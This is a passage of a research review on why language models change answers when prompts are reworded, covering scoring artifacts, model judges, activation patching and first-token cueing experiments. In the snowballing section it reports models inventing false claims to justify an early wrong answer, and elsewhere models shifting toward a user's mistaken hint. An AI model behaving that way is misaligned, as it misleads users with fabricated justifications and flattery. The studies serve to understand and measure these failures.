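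### The case that prompt sensitivity is mostly a scoring error

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from how answers were scored. They tested seven models, four open and three commercial, on six benchmarks. They placed each question in 12 templates, or fixed surrounding texts. For the multiple-choice tests, the templates varied the instructions, the option labels and the requested form of the answer. One included an instruction to reply "I have chosen option" followed by the choice, while another numbered the options from 1 to 4 and ended with "Response:". The question itself stayed the same, whereas Brittlebench garbled or paraphrased its questions.

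The team scored the multiple-choice tests in two ways. The conventional method compared the probabilities of the options. The other used a second language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, as a judge. It received the question, the correct answer and the full response, and checked whether the response matched the correct answer. All the tested models used greedy decoding, so sampling could not cause differences between templates.

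The largest contrast was for Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science test. Under probability scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Under the model judge, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. The same model opened every response with "The" in the tests by Cappelletti and colleagues, which probably explains much of the variation.

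Rankings also became more stable. On ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between the rankings of the four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The improvement for the same models was smaller on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 for GPQA under the judge, but that figure includes the three commercial models. Adding clearly stronger models makes a ranking look more stable even if the order of the weaker ones keeps changing.

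Llama 2 7B, an older model, showed the same pattern. When the judge scored its answers, the standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points and its average accuracy rose from 37 to 56 percent, so the stability is not limited to newer models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a carefully designed rule-based scorer that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's, so the scorer doesn't have to be a language model as long as it identifies answers correctly.

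### Model judges are also sensitive to wording

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how much the verdicts of 25 model judges depend on the wording of the grading instructions, using 880 items from four kinds of task. In one kind, the judge decides whether a statement is true, and the instructions use the phrase "factually correct" in one version and "accurate" in another.

Each judge evaluated every item under two wordings and also received the same prompt twice. Bellibatlu and colleagues then subtracted the agreement rate between repeats from the agreement rate between wordings. For example, Claude Haiku gave a summary the same coherence rating 99.8 percent of the time when the prompt was repeated and 79.2 percent when it was reworded. Rewording therefore lowered agreement by 20.6 percentage points beyond the judge's random variation.

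| Task | Average loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

These averages leave out results from judges that often gave different ratings when the same prompt was repeated. Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its rating. When the researchers reduced the scale to high and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. Several judges came from the same company and are likely to share weaknesses. After accounting for this, the researchers could establish only for coherence and factual accuracy that the loss was larger than two points, their threshold for practical importance.

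This does not overturn the findings of Hua and colleagues, because their judge had an easier task. It compared a response with a known correct answer, which none of the four JudgeSense tasks involves. Its instructions were also the same for all 12 templates within a benchmark, so sensitivity to those instructions could shift all the scores but could not create differences between templates. The judge's verdicts agreed closely with those of three human annotators, with a kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Kappa was lower, at 0.67, for NarrativeQA, which has free-form answers about stories, but the annotators also disagreed with one another more often on that test.

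Scoring can still be unreliable when the judge has a reference answer for comparison. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) finds that the same judge model can reach different verdicts on the correctness of trivia answers when its prompt changes. Some of the disputed items had faulty reference answers or asked about facts that change over time. A study of prompt sensitivity should therefore keep the judge and its instructions fixed and check a sample of verdicts by hand.

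### Stable averages with changing answers

In the human check by Hua and colleagues, annotators marked one model's responses to 50 questions for each benchmark, under all 12 templates. The table shows how many questions had the same result, right or wrong, under every template.

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% |
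| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 9B | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 9B | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% |
| GPQA | Gemma 2 9B | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

In Hua and colleagues' study, 27 percent of the questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others, and on GPQA the share was 48 percent. Hua and colleagues treat the consistency of the other 73 percent as evidence that templates hardly matter. People read these answers in full, so first-token scoring and pattern matching can't have caused the changes. A few changes may reflect unclear responses, which the annotators had to mark as wrong.

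The chance that a single rewording changes the result, measured as two randomly chosen templates disagreeing on a question, is between about 4.5 and 15 percent. This is lower than the 27 percent of questions counted as unstable, because one failure in 12 templates is enough to count a question as unstable. Twelve templates form 66 pairs. If a question fails under only one template, 11 of the pairs give different results, and if it fails under six, 36 do. The range therefore runs from 0.27 × 11/66 to 0.27 × 36/66.

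On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation of only half a point, although 14 percent of the sampled questions changed. These two figures are compatible. Suppose a benchmark has N questions, a share f of them is unstable, and each unstable question is right with probability p under any template, independently of the others. The standard deviation of the accuracy across templates is then:

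SD = √( f × p × (1 − p) / N )

With 1,000 questions, f = 0.14 and p = 0.5, the result is √(0.14 × 0.25 / 1,000) = 0.0059, or about 0.6 points. If 14 percent of the answers changed independently, the expected deviation would therefore be about as small as the one for Gemma 2. With the same share of unstable answers, it would be even smaller on a larger benchmark.

The small deviation does rule out a template that pushes many questions in the same direction. If one template made the model fail on all 140 unstable questions and another made it succeed on all of them, accuracy would differ by 14 points. At most, the results of Hua and colleagues show that, with accurate scoring, none of their templates made the models much better or worse overall. A model could still answer a particular question differently under different templates.

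Other studies also find little or no change in average accuracy but many changes in individual results when the question itself changes. Faghih and colleagues found this while avoiding both shortcuts. They graded free-form answers and treated equivalent numbers, such as 0.25 and 1/4, as the same. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) covers four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of human tissue. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on their accuracy but changed their answers to 8 to 23 percent of the items.

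Accuracy is also a poor guide to which prompt is most stable. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) compares prompts for extracting information from medical records using Llama 3 70B. Prompts with similar accuracy differed widely in how often paraphrasing changed their results, and some of the most accurate were unstable.

Scoring errors often cause the swings of tens of points between harmless templates and the resulting changes in model rankings, especially in studies that used first-token probabilities with chat models. But they cannot explain every large effect. Typedbench, for example, reports a 24-point range for models that write no free text. Accurate scoring and a large benchmark remove much of the problem for someone comparing models. Someone who asks one question once can't rely on an average, so the share of individual answers that change is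 a more useful measure for them.

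## Why does a change of wording change the answer?

Some changes of wording carry information, and a model should respond to them. For changes that carry none, researchers have proposed three explanations: models do better with familiar wordings, they encode prompts partly by form instead of meaning, and particular words trigger associations learned in training. Each explanation has some experimental support, but the experiments do not yet show, step by step, how a specific rewording leads to a specific wrong answer.

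### Wordings that carry information

A question's wording can reveal what the user believes. "When did Sydney become the capital of Australia?" presupposes that Sydney is the capital, which is false, and "What is the capital of Australia? I think it's Sydney" gives the same wrong answer as a hint. A person's belief is some evidence about the answer, so moving towards the user's suggestion can be reasonable if the model has no strong evidence for either of two cities. It is a fault if the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

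Sun and Kok (2024), in *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, added a misleading sentence to the end of two-choice questions. The sentence reflected a user's bias, for example by hinting at the expected answer. Accuracy fell for all four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Mistral). The models' attention weights towards the wrong option also rose, but this correlation does not show that the shift in attention caused the errors.

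A model is wrong to give the same answer to a statement and its negation. For example, if it agrees that event organisers should be able to ask for a vaccination certificate, it should disagree that they should not be able to.

Many changes of wording keep the meaning in some contexts and change it in others. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the example of "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub", which mean the same only if the club is a nightclub. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) argues that wording can also affect which task the model infers from the prompt. A changed answer is evidence of a fault only if the correct answer stayed the same.

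### Familiar wordings

The oldest of the three explanations is that models do better with text that resembles their training data. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is low when the model finds each token of a text easy to predict:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × [log P(u₁) + log P(u₂ | u₁) + … + log P(u_N | u₁ … u_N₋₁)] )

Here u₁ to u_N are the tokens of the text. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) compared many prompts for the same tasks and found that those with lower perplexity generally worked better. This was a correlation, and prompts with high perplexity may also be less clear.

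Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, looked for the effect inside ten open models. They trained small classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using only the model's internal vector at the last token. They then made the statements less familiar by adding typos or stray punctuation, or by using the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

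For Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form and fell as perplexity rose. The team also trained and tested the classifiers on the altered statements, so the drop was not just a failure to transfer from one wording to another. AUC fell about as fast on questions that the model normally answered correctly. Larger models were not clearly more robust, and the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, was the least robust with one type of classifier.

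Some of the results do not fit the familiarity explanation. Translating the statements into French or Spanish barely changed their perplexity but made true and false statements much harder to separate. Topics with more familiar wording were not more robust either. Electrical engineering held up well despite its high perplexity, while US history degraded sharply despite its low perplexity. Because the researchers made the alterations themselves, the experiment does show that the alterations caused the loss of separability. The evidence for the role of familiarity is still only correlational, since typos also change how words are split into tokens. The experiment also does not show that the model answers questions using the information the classifier reads.

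Familiarity could also mean that a model has memorised particular test questions. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) paraphrased questions from the ARC science test and found that two models with 7 billion parameters were less accurate on them, which may be a sign of memorised wording. The effect on average scores is probably small, as it was for most models in Brittlebench. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), the best of nine models, Gemma 3 12B, scored 56.7 percent on the original MMLU questions and 55.5 or 54.3 percent on paraphrases, depending on the paraphrasing method.

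### Prompts grouped by form

In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) found that the vectors small models produced while playing text games depended more on the format of the prompt than on its meaning. They wrote the same information about a game in four formats: separate lines, the same lines in another order, tagged sections and ordinary prose. The vectors for different game situations in one format had a cosine similarity close to 1, while those for the same situation in different formats had a similarity below 0.5.

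This is compatible with the similarities close to 1.0 that Peng and colleagues found, because they only reworded short requests, whereas Aissi and colleagues changed the layout of the whole prompt. Similarities this high are also hard to interpret without a comparison, since in the games even different situations had similarities close to 1.0.

Behaviour in the games also depended on the format. After reinforcement learning (training by reward) with a single format, two of the models succeeded in more than 90 percent of household tasks written in that format but did notably worse in other formats. Training can also reduce this problem by making a model's representations of different formats more similar.

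Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, derived a formula that connects distances inside the network to differences in the output. Let h₀ and h₁ be the internal vectors for two wordings, and let y be the correct answer's token. If the vectors are close together, then approximately:

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖gradient at h₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector. The gradient describes how fast the log probability changes as the internal vector moves. If the gradient has length 0.05 and the vectors are 10 apart, the log probabilities can differ by at most 0.5, so one probability is at most about 1.65 times the other.

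Liu and Chu gave 11 small models (at most 4 billion parameters) multiple-choice questions written in 12 templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between wordings grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. By contrast, an image classifier mostly moved pictures of the same class closer together in its first three stages. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, which can lead to different answers.

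This argument has several weaknesses. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a large distance does not guarantee different answers. The approximation holds for small distances, and 70 may not be small. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length 1. Such vectors can be at most 2 apart, so the language model's vectors cannot have been on the same scale. Distances between unscaled vectors can grow just because the vectors get longer.

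In the same experiments, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did, except in the two smaller GPT-2 models. The first-token scoring problem probably explains part of this. A letter is the natural next token after the templates that end with "Answer:", but not after those that end with the last answer option.

Models also seem to encode some information independently of phrasing. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports that taking an internal vector from some prompts and inserting it into another changed a model's behaviour. This still worked when researchers averaged the vector over three phrasings and inserted it into a prompt with a fourth. The intervention shows that the information shared across phrasings affects the output. The internal vectors therefore seem to hold both the meaning of a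 prompt and its phrasing.

### Words that trigger associations

A single word may change an answer because the model learned to associate it with something during training. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Peek into Token Bias* with variants of a famous puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. The puzzle describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, which is wrong because two things together can never be more probable than one of them alone.

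Each model answered every problem before and after a change. Let n₁₂ be the number of problems it got right only before the change, and n₂₁ the number it got right only after. If the change made no difference, the two numbers should be about equal, and this statistic should usually lie between −2 and 2:

z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / √(n₂₁ + n₁₂)

In one test, the researchers replaced a tempting detail, like Linda's feminism, with an unrelated one, such as a hobby. Of 400 problems, GPT-3.5 got 160 right only after the change and 4 right only before it (z = 156 / √164 = 12.2), so the original detail had clearly misled the model.

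In the best-known result, Jiang and colleagues gave models one solved example before each of 500 problems, and the models did worse when the example was about "Bob" instead of "Linda". The researchers attribute this to the name Linda, which appears often in writing about the puzzle used as the example. However, the Bob example also has a different age, biography and pair of options, and lists the options in the opposite order. The experiment therefore shows that the familiar example helped, but not that the name was the reason.

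Two other tests changed less of the text. Replacing a celebrity with an unknown person, such as "Taylor Swift" with "Lauren", improved accuracy on problems where the celebrity's fame suggested the wrong option. Replacing "all" and "some" with equivalent expressions in logic problems lowered accuracy for most models. Because the researchers made these changes and measured their effects, the tests show that the wording affected accuracy. They do not show what happened inside the models, or that frequent pairings in the training data created the association. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

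Someone who can say whether the Danube or the Nile is longer can also say which is shorter. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models to compare pairs of rivers, buildings, cities and other items, using three wordings that asked for the larger item and three that asked for the smaller. Accuracy tended to be lower when the question asked for the smaller item. The gap shrank as models got larger and was negligible for Qwen 3 32B.

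Missing knowledge does not explain most of the models' wrong comparisons. The numbers the models gave when asked about each item separately put the items in the right order more often than their direct comparisons did. Their choices also depended on superficial cues. In a sample that balanced the cues against one another, Qwen 3 1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favoured. Across the models, accuracy was roughly 1.1 to 1.25 times as high when the larger item was also the more popular one. Associations with words such as "longest" had a slightly weaker effect.

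A preference for famous items could explain why models do worse when asked for the smaller item. A model that tends to name the Nile whatever the question will answer correctly when asked which river is longer, but not when asked which is shorter. But Lehmann and colleagues studied only the models' outputs, so the mechanism behind the gap remains unknown.

### Tracing the change through the network

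Researchers use activation patching to find where in a network a change of wording affects the answer. They run the model on the original text and save its internal vectors. They then run it on the reworded text, replace one vector with its saved counterpart, and check whether the original answer returns.

*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) applied this to 239 political statements. Four models rated their agreement from 1 to 7, with 30 sampled answers per prompt. Two of the rewrites reversed the meaning and four preserved it. The table shows the typical shift, in points on the rating scale, for the four that preserved it.

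| Change | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Request" becomes "make a request" | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Active becomes passive, or the reverse | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| "What they should request is …" | 1.20 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| "It is … that they should request" | 1.23 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

Two answers to the same prompt typically differed by 0.2 to 0.6 points. The shifts in the table come from averages of 30 answers, which vary much less, so random variation cannot explain most of the shifts. The larger models shifted less, but they also gave more neutral or uncertain answers, so they may not be more consistent in a useful sense.

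For the patching, Huang and colleagues replaced vectors only at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer. They replaced either the output of a whole layer or the output of one of its two main parts: attention and the feed-forward network, which processes each position on its own. Replacing the whole output of a middle or late layer did the most to restore the original answer, and replacing only one part's output did much less. The pattern was similar for rewrites that preserved the meaning and rewrites that reversed it, but the team patched meaning-preserving rewrites only in the two models with 4 billion parameters.

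This evidence is causal, but it doesn't show where the shift in the answer began. The output of a late layer at the last position contains most of what the model has computed for its answer, so replacing it should restore the original answer wherever the shift began. Huang and colleagues therefore say that they found places where an intervention is sufficient to restore the answer, not the origin of the shift.

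Liu and Chu ran a similar experiment with the same limitation. They overwrote the internal vector for one wording with the vector for another and measured the remaining difference in the correct answer's log probability. For Qwen 1.5 4B on ARC, the original difference was 2.49, so one wording made the correct answer about 12 times as probable as the other. The difference fell to 1.66 when they overwrote the vector a quarter of the way through the network, to 1.06 when they did so halfway through, and to 0.73, or a factor of about two, at three quarters. The limitation is that a later replacement leaves less computation in which the two runs can diverge.

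Even detailed tracing may not reveal a single cause. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) examines how Llama 3.2 3B counts repeated tokens when the correct answer is 10. Of five wordings of the instruction, one produced 14, two produced 8 and two produced 10. For both the wording that produced 14 and one that produced 10, the model's internal state pointed to 10 just before a late layer that seemed to be involved in the error. The researchers concluded that the trigger lay earlier in the network but could not identify one mechanism that explained all five results.

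### Which kinds of rewording matter most

Changing the structure of a sentence often affects the answer more than changing its words, as in the labelling study and Alkaeed's medical tests described earlier. The political statements fit this pattern, since replacing "request" with "make a request" had the smallest effect for all four models.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes an internal direction that separates honest from dishonest answers almost perfectly on the original questions. On reworded questions, its AUC for Llama 3.1 8B fell to 0.59 with new words or a new structure, and to 0.58 after translation into another language and back. The direction came from the original wordings alone, so the drop shows that it transfers poorly to new wordings, not that the model gave different answers.

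The amount of text that changes also matters, and restructuring a sentence usually changes more of it than replacing one word does. Liu and Chu made a fairer comparison by applying one to three typos, formatting errors or synonym replacements to each prompt. Typos usually moved the model's internal vectors furthest and synonyms least, probably because typos break familiar words into unusual tokens. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether replacing words matters more than shifting their positions.

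There is less evidence about changes to discourse, meaning the order and emphasis of information. In the political study, the two constructions with the largest effects, "It is … that" and "What … is", mainly change emphasis. In the comparisons by Lehmann and colleagues, the order of the two items influenced the models more than popularity or word associations did.

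## Why does the first token decide so much?

A rewording can change a whole answer by changing only its first token, because the first token leaves little freedom for the rest. Suppose a model splits city names into two tokens and gives "Can", "Syd" and "Mel" probabilities of 0.470, 0.425 and 0.105, as in the Australian example. Entropy measures how open this choice is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … )

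Here the entropy is 1.38 bits. Once "Syd" is in the text, "ney" is almost the only sensible continuation. If it has a probability of 0.99 and one other token has the remaining 0.01, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. The model would have completed "Canberra" just as easily if "Can" had been chosen instead.

### Models that justify a wrong opening

The first token can also affect the explanation that follows the answer. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, such as whether 9,677 is a prime number. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 percent of the time, although the questions need several steps of calculation and the network makes only one pass before producing the first token. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 is not prime and then claimed that 13 × 745 = 9,677, though the product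 is 9,685. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, it answered that it is not.

Zhang and colleagues used the term "hallucination snowballing" for when a model makes an early mistake and then adds false claims to support it. When asked about its own false claims in a new conversation, GPT-4 rejected 87 percent of them, and GPT-3.5 rejected 67 percent. The correct answer to these checks was "no", so a general tendency to say "no" could have raised both figures. The study also didn't change the models' opening words, so it could not show whether a different opening would have prevented the later claims.

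In a later experiment that did change the opening, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 answers to SimpleQA questions in which one of three models stated a wrong fact and built on it. When they replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 percent. Substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much. When they asked each question again on its own, the models answered correctly in only 2 of the 111 cases.

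The opening therefore affected what the models wrote, but it did not keep them from giving a correct answer they had learned. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, whereas Zhang and colleagues used claims that the models could often check, so snowballing may still involve suppressed knowledge on easier questions. The size of the drop is also hard to interpret because Sadi and colleagues had selected the answers for containing further claims, so almost any new continuation might have had fewer errors.

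None of the 111 original answers contained a self-correction, but some models do recover from a bad start. *Judge Decoding* (2025) forced Llama 405B to begin with wrong tokens, and the model often returned to a correct answer or pointed out that its own text was wrong.

### First-Token Cueing

If a wrong first token causes an error, supplying the right one should fix it. In October 2026, Sok and colleagues tested this with a method they call First-Token Cueing. They insert the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's response, and the model continues with greedy decoding. Because the method requires the correct answer, it is useful for studying errors but not for fixing them in practice. The idea comes from research showing that people with a word on the tip of their tongue can often say it once they hear its first sound.

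The team tested 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters. The models answered three sets of English questions (TriviaQA, NQ-Open and WebQuestions) without reasoning first. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the answers. Its grades matched 93 percent of 200 labels that one of the researchers had checked, and in nearly all of its mistakes it marked a correct answer wrong.

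The main results exclude questions with single-token answers, about a tenth of the English questions, because the cue would be the whole answer. Even when given the whole answer, the models sometimes failed. For example, Llama 3.1 8B sometimes turned "Cow" into "Cowpox".

The entropy peak at the first answer token was a good predictor of wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, first-token entropy alone separated right from wrong answers nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer. Across the 16 models, its AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

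The cue corrected 40 to 50 percent of the wrong answers in all but the three weakest of the 16 models. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Wrong answers without the cue | Wrong answers corrected by the cue | Right answers made wrong by the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 93.8% | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 85.0% | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 46.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3% | 44.6% | 4.9% |
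| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.3% | 44.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.0% | 46.7% | 4.2% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy from 62 to 76 percent. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of them in all but the smallest models.

The cue worked best when the model had nearly chosen the right token already. On average across the models, it corrected 65.5 percent of errors when the right token had ranked second to fifth, and 30.3 percent when it had ranked below 1,000th. Longer cues added less, and for Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all the longer cues combined. In the largest model of each family, 15 to 19 percent of errors remained even after the model received the complete answer, presumably because it kept writing or because the judge wrongly rejected the response.

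Sok and colleagues also checked whether any prefilled text would help:

- A random token lowered accuracy in every model, by an average of 22.7 percentage points.
- A plausible wrong token, the most probable one among the model's own wrong candidates, lowered the accuracy of the two Llama 3.1 models by 7 to 15 points. The correct token raised it by 9 to 23 points on the same questions.
- The generic phrase "Given the question, my answer is:" changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by less than one point on each set of questions.

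The last result is consistent with the large gains that Cappelletti and colleagues found with similar phrases. Their phrases made models answer multiple-choice questions with an option letter, whereas the models here were already answering directly.

### Does the cue give the answer away?

The main objection to these results is that the cue contains information about the answer. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may well guess Paris after hearing that it starts with "P". A model correcting its answer after the cue therefore does not prove that it had stored the fact.

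Some of the gain clearly comes from this information. The cue helped more when the first token was longer. It helped in all seven languages of a translated test, but by different amounts. It raised Gemma 3 27B's accuracy by 20.1 points in English but only 6.6 in Russian. With the model's tokenizer, the first token is a single character in 65 percent of the Russian answers, compared with 38 percent of the English ones.

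Sok and colleagues tested how many right answers the models could reach without the cue. For each question, they took the most probable first tokens, up to a total probability of 95 percent, and completed each one greedily. They counted an error as recovered if any completion was correct, which is equivalent to always choosing the best of these first tokens.

| Model | Was the right start among the candidates? | Share of errors | Corrected by the cue | Recovered by perfect selection |
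|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 43% | 54.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 57% | 40.4% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 41% | 49.6% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 59% | 44.6% | 22.6% |

For 43 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's errors, the right start was among the model's candidates, but its answer began with another. The cue identified which candidate to use. Perfect selection corrected even more of these errors than the cue did because it could try every candidate. It also corrected some of the remaining errors, since a question can have several accepted answers that begin differently. Overall, perfect selection would correct about 41 percent of this model's errors, which is the ceiling for any method that only chooses among these starts.

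The objection is strongest for the other 57 percent, where the cue supplied a start that the model was very unlikely to produce on its own. Sok and colleagues designed a crossed-cue control for these questions. They paired questions that had the same type of answer, such as two places, and gave the model each question once with the first token of the correct answer and once with the first token of the partner question's answer. For example, the question about the 1900 Olympics might get "P" for Paris and "L" for London. If the model has no knowledge of the answer, it should continue both starts with similar confidence.

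The comparison used pairs of starts whose original probabilities differed by a factor of at most about 2.7. Each token was the right start for one question and the wrong start for the other, to control for tokens that always lead to a confident continuation, as "Leon" leads to "ardo". A continuation is confident if its average entropy is low.

Both cues usually made the model abandon its original answer, at about the same rate. But Llama 3.1 8B continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one in 66.7 percent of cases, Llama 3.1 70B in 65.0 percent, Qwen 2.5 7B in 64.2 percent and Gemma 3 12B in 60.0 percent, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The models therefore had some information about the right answer beyond its type and the initial probability of its first token.

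If a model always continues the right start more confidently when it has stored the fact, and does so half the time when it hasn't, a result of 66.7 percent would mean that it had stored the fact for a third of the questions, and 60 percent would mean a fifth. The true share could be higher, because confidence is a noisy signal even for stored facts. It could also be lower, because "place" is a broad type and the partner's token may suit the question badly. Finer types, such as city and country, weakened the preference only slightly. On a measure that combined both questions in each pair, it fell from 72.2 to 68.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

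The model also reaches many of the same answers when it reasons without the cue. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write 16 chains of thought per question. At least one chain was correct for 77 percent of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59 percent of all errors. With 16 attempts, some correct answers could be lucky guesses, but the overlap suggests that the cue often helps the model recall a fact it already holds.

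### Why a search by the model gains little

If a model continues the right start more confidently than a wrong one, it might be able to find the right start by itself. Sok and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. For each letter from A to Z and each digit, they took the most probable token that begins with it and let the model complete the answer. They chose among the 36 answers using only the model's probabilities. The table compares this search with other methods, scored by exact match with an accepted answer.

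| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% |
| Most common of 16 sampled answers | 51.6% |
| 36 starts, most probable complete answer | 52.2% |
| Beam search with 8 unfinished answers | 53.0% |
| 36 starts, most probable continuation, ignoring the first token | 45.7% |
| 36 starts, perfect selection | 64.2% |
| Correct first token supplied | 64.9% |

The search had good coverage, with a correct answer among the candidates 64.2 percent of the time. The problem was selecting that answer without knowing which one was correct. When its own first character was wrong, the model continued the right character more confidently than a typical alternative 82.7 percent of the time, but more confidently than its own wrong choice only 39.9 percent of the time.

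In a real search, the right start has to outscore the model's most probable one, and the scores come from the same model that gave the wrong token a higher probability. The crossed-cue control had removed this obstacle by comparing two starts of similar probability. Ignoring the first token's probability corrected more errors but also replaced many right answers with wrong ones. Methods that branch over several first tokens face the same difficulty. Sok and colleagues conclude that choosing better will require evidence from outside the model, such as retrieved documents.

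### The first token and the wording of the prompt

A model can have access to a fact under one prompt but not another. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied this in a different paper also called *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions, and looked for cases in which the same question led to the right answer in one prompt format and a wrong first token in another.

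They then used activation patching to insert the successful run's vector into the failing run, at the last position and about three quarters of the way through the network. This made the right first token rank first in 56 to 89 percent of the failing cases, depending on the model, compared with at most 12 percent when the vector came from a different question. Each model was tested on only 18 to 45 pairs of prompts, and replacing the vector this late has the same limitation as in the earlier patching experiments. Still, the experiment connects the two effects by showing that a change of format can weaken the signal for a particular fact so much that another token ranks first.

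In another test, Ruscio and Thompson took cases where the model had failed and edited the final context vector to raise the correct first token's score to the level typical of the model's successful answers. That token then ranked first in 83 to 92 percent of the failures, while random edits of the same size almost never worked. But the complete answer was correct in only about 30 to 38 percent, because the model often began with the right token and then completed a wrong name.

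### Probability split between spellings

A wrong token can also win when the model gives more probability to the right answer. Suppose someone asks what the capital of Russia was in 1900, and the model gives these invented probabilities for the first token:

| First token | Answer it begins | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Saint | Saint Petersburg | 0.20 |
| St | St Petersburg | 0.15 |
| Petersburg | Petersburg | 0.10 |
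| Moscow | Moscow | 0.30 |
| All other tokens, each below 0.05 | Various | 0.25 |

The spellings of the right answer, Saint Petersburg, have a total probability of 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.45, and the wrong answer, Moscow, has 0.30. Greedy decoding compares single tokens, so it picks "Moscow". A method that added up the probabilities of the spellings would pick Saint Petersburg.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, give a real example in which the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. Three tokens that begin accepted names for it had probabilities of 0.244, 0.131 and 0.115, but the model chose "Mos", which had 0.312. The researchers define a commitment failure as a wrong answer given when the first tokens of all accepted names had a combined probability of at least 0.2. They tested nine instruction-tuned models on 3,000 trivia questions each. The table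 shows six of the models.

| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures, as a share of wrong answers | Commitment failures with a wrong first token, as a share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |

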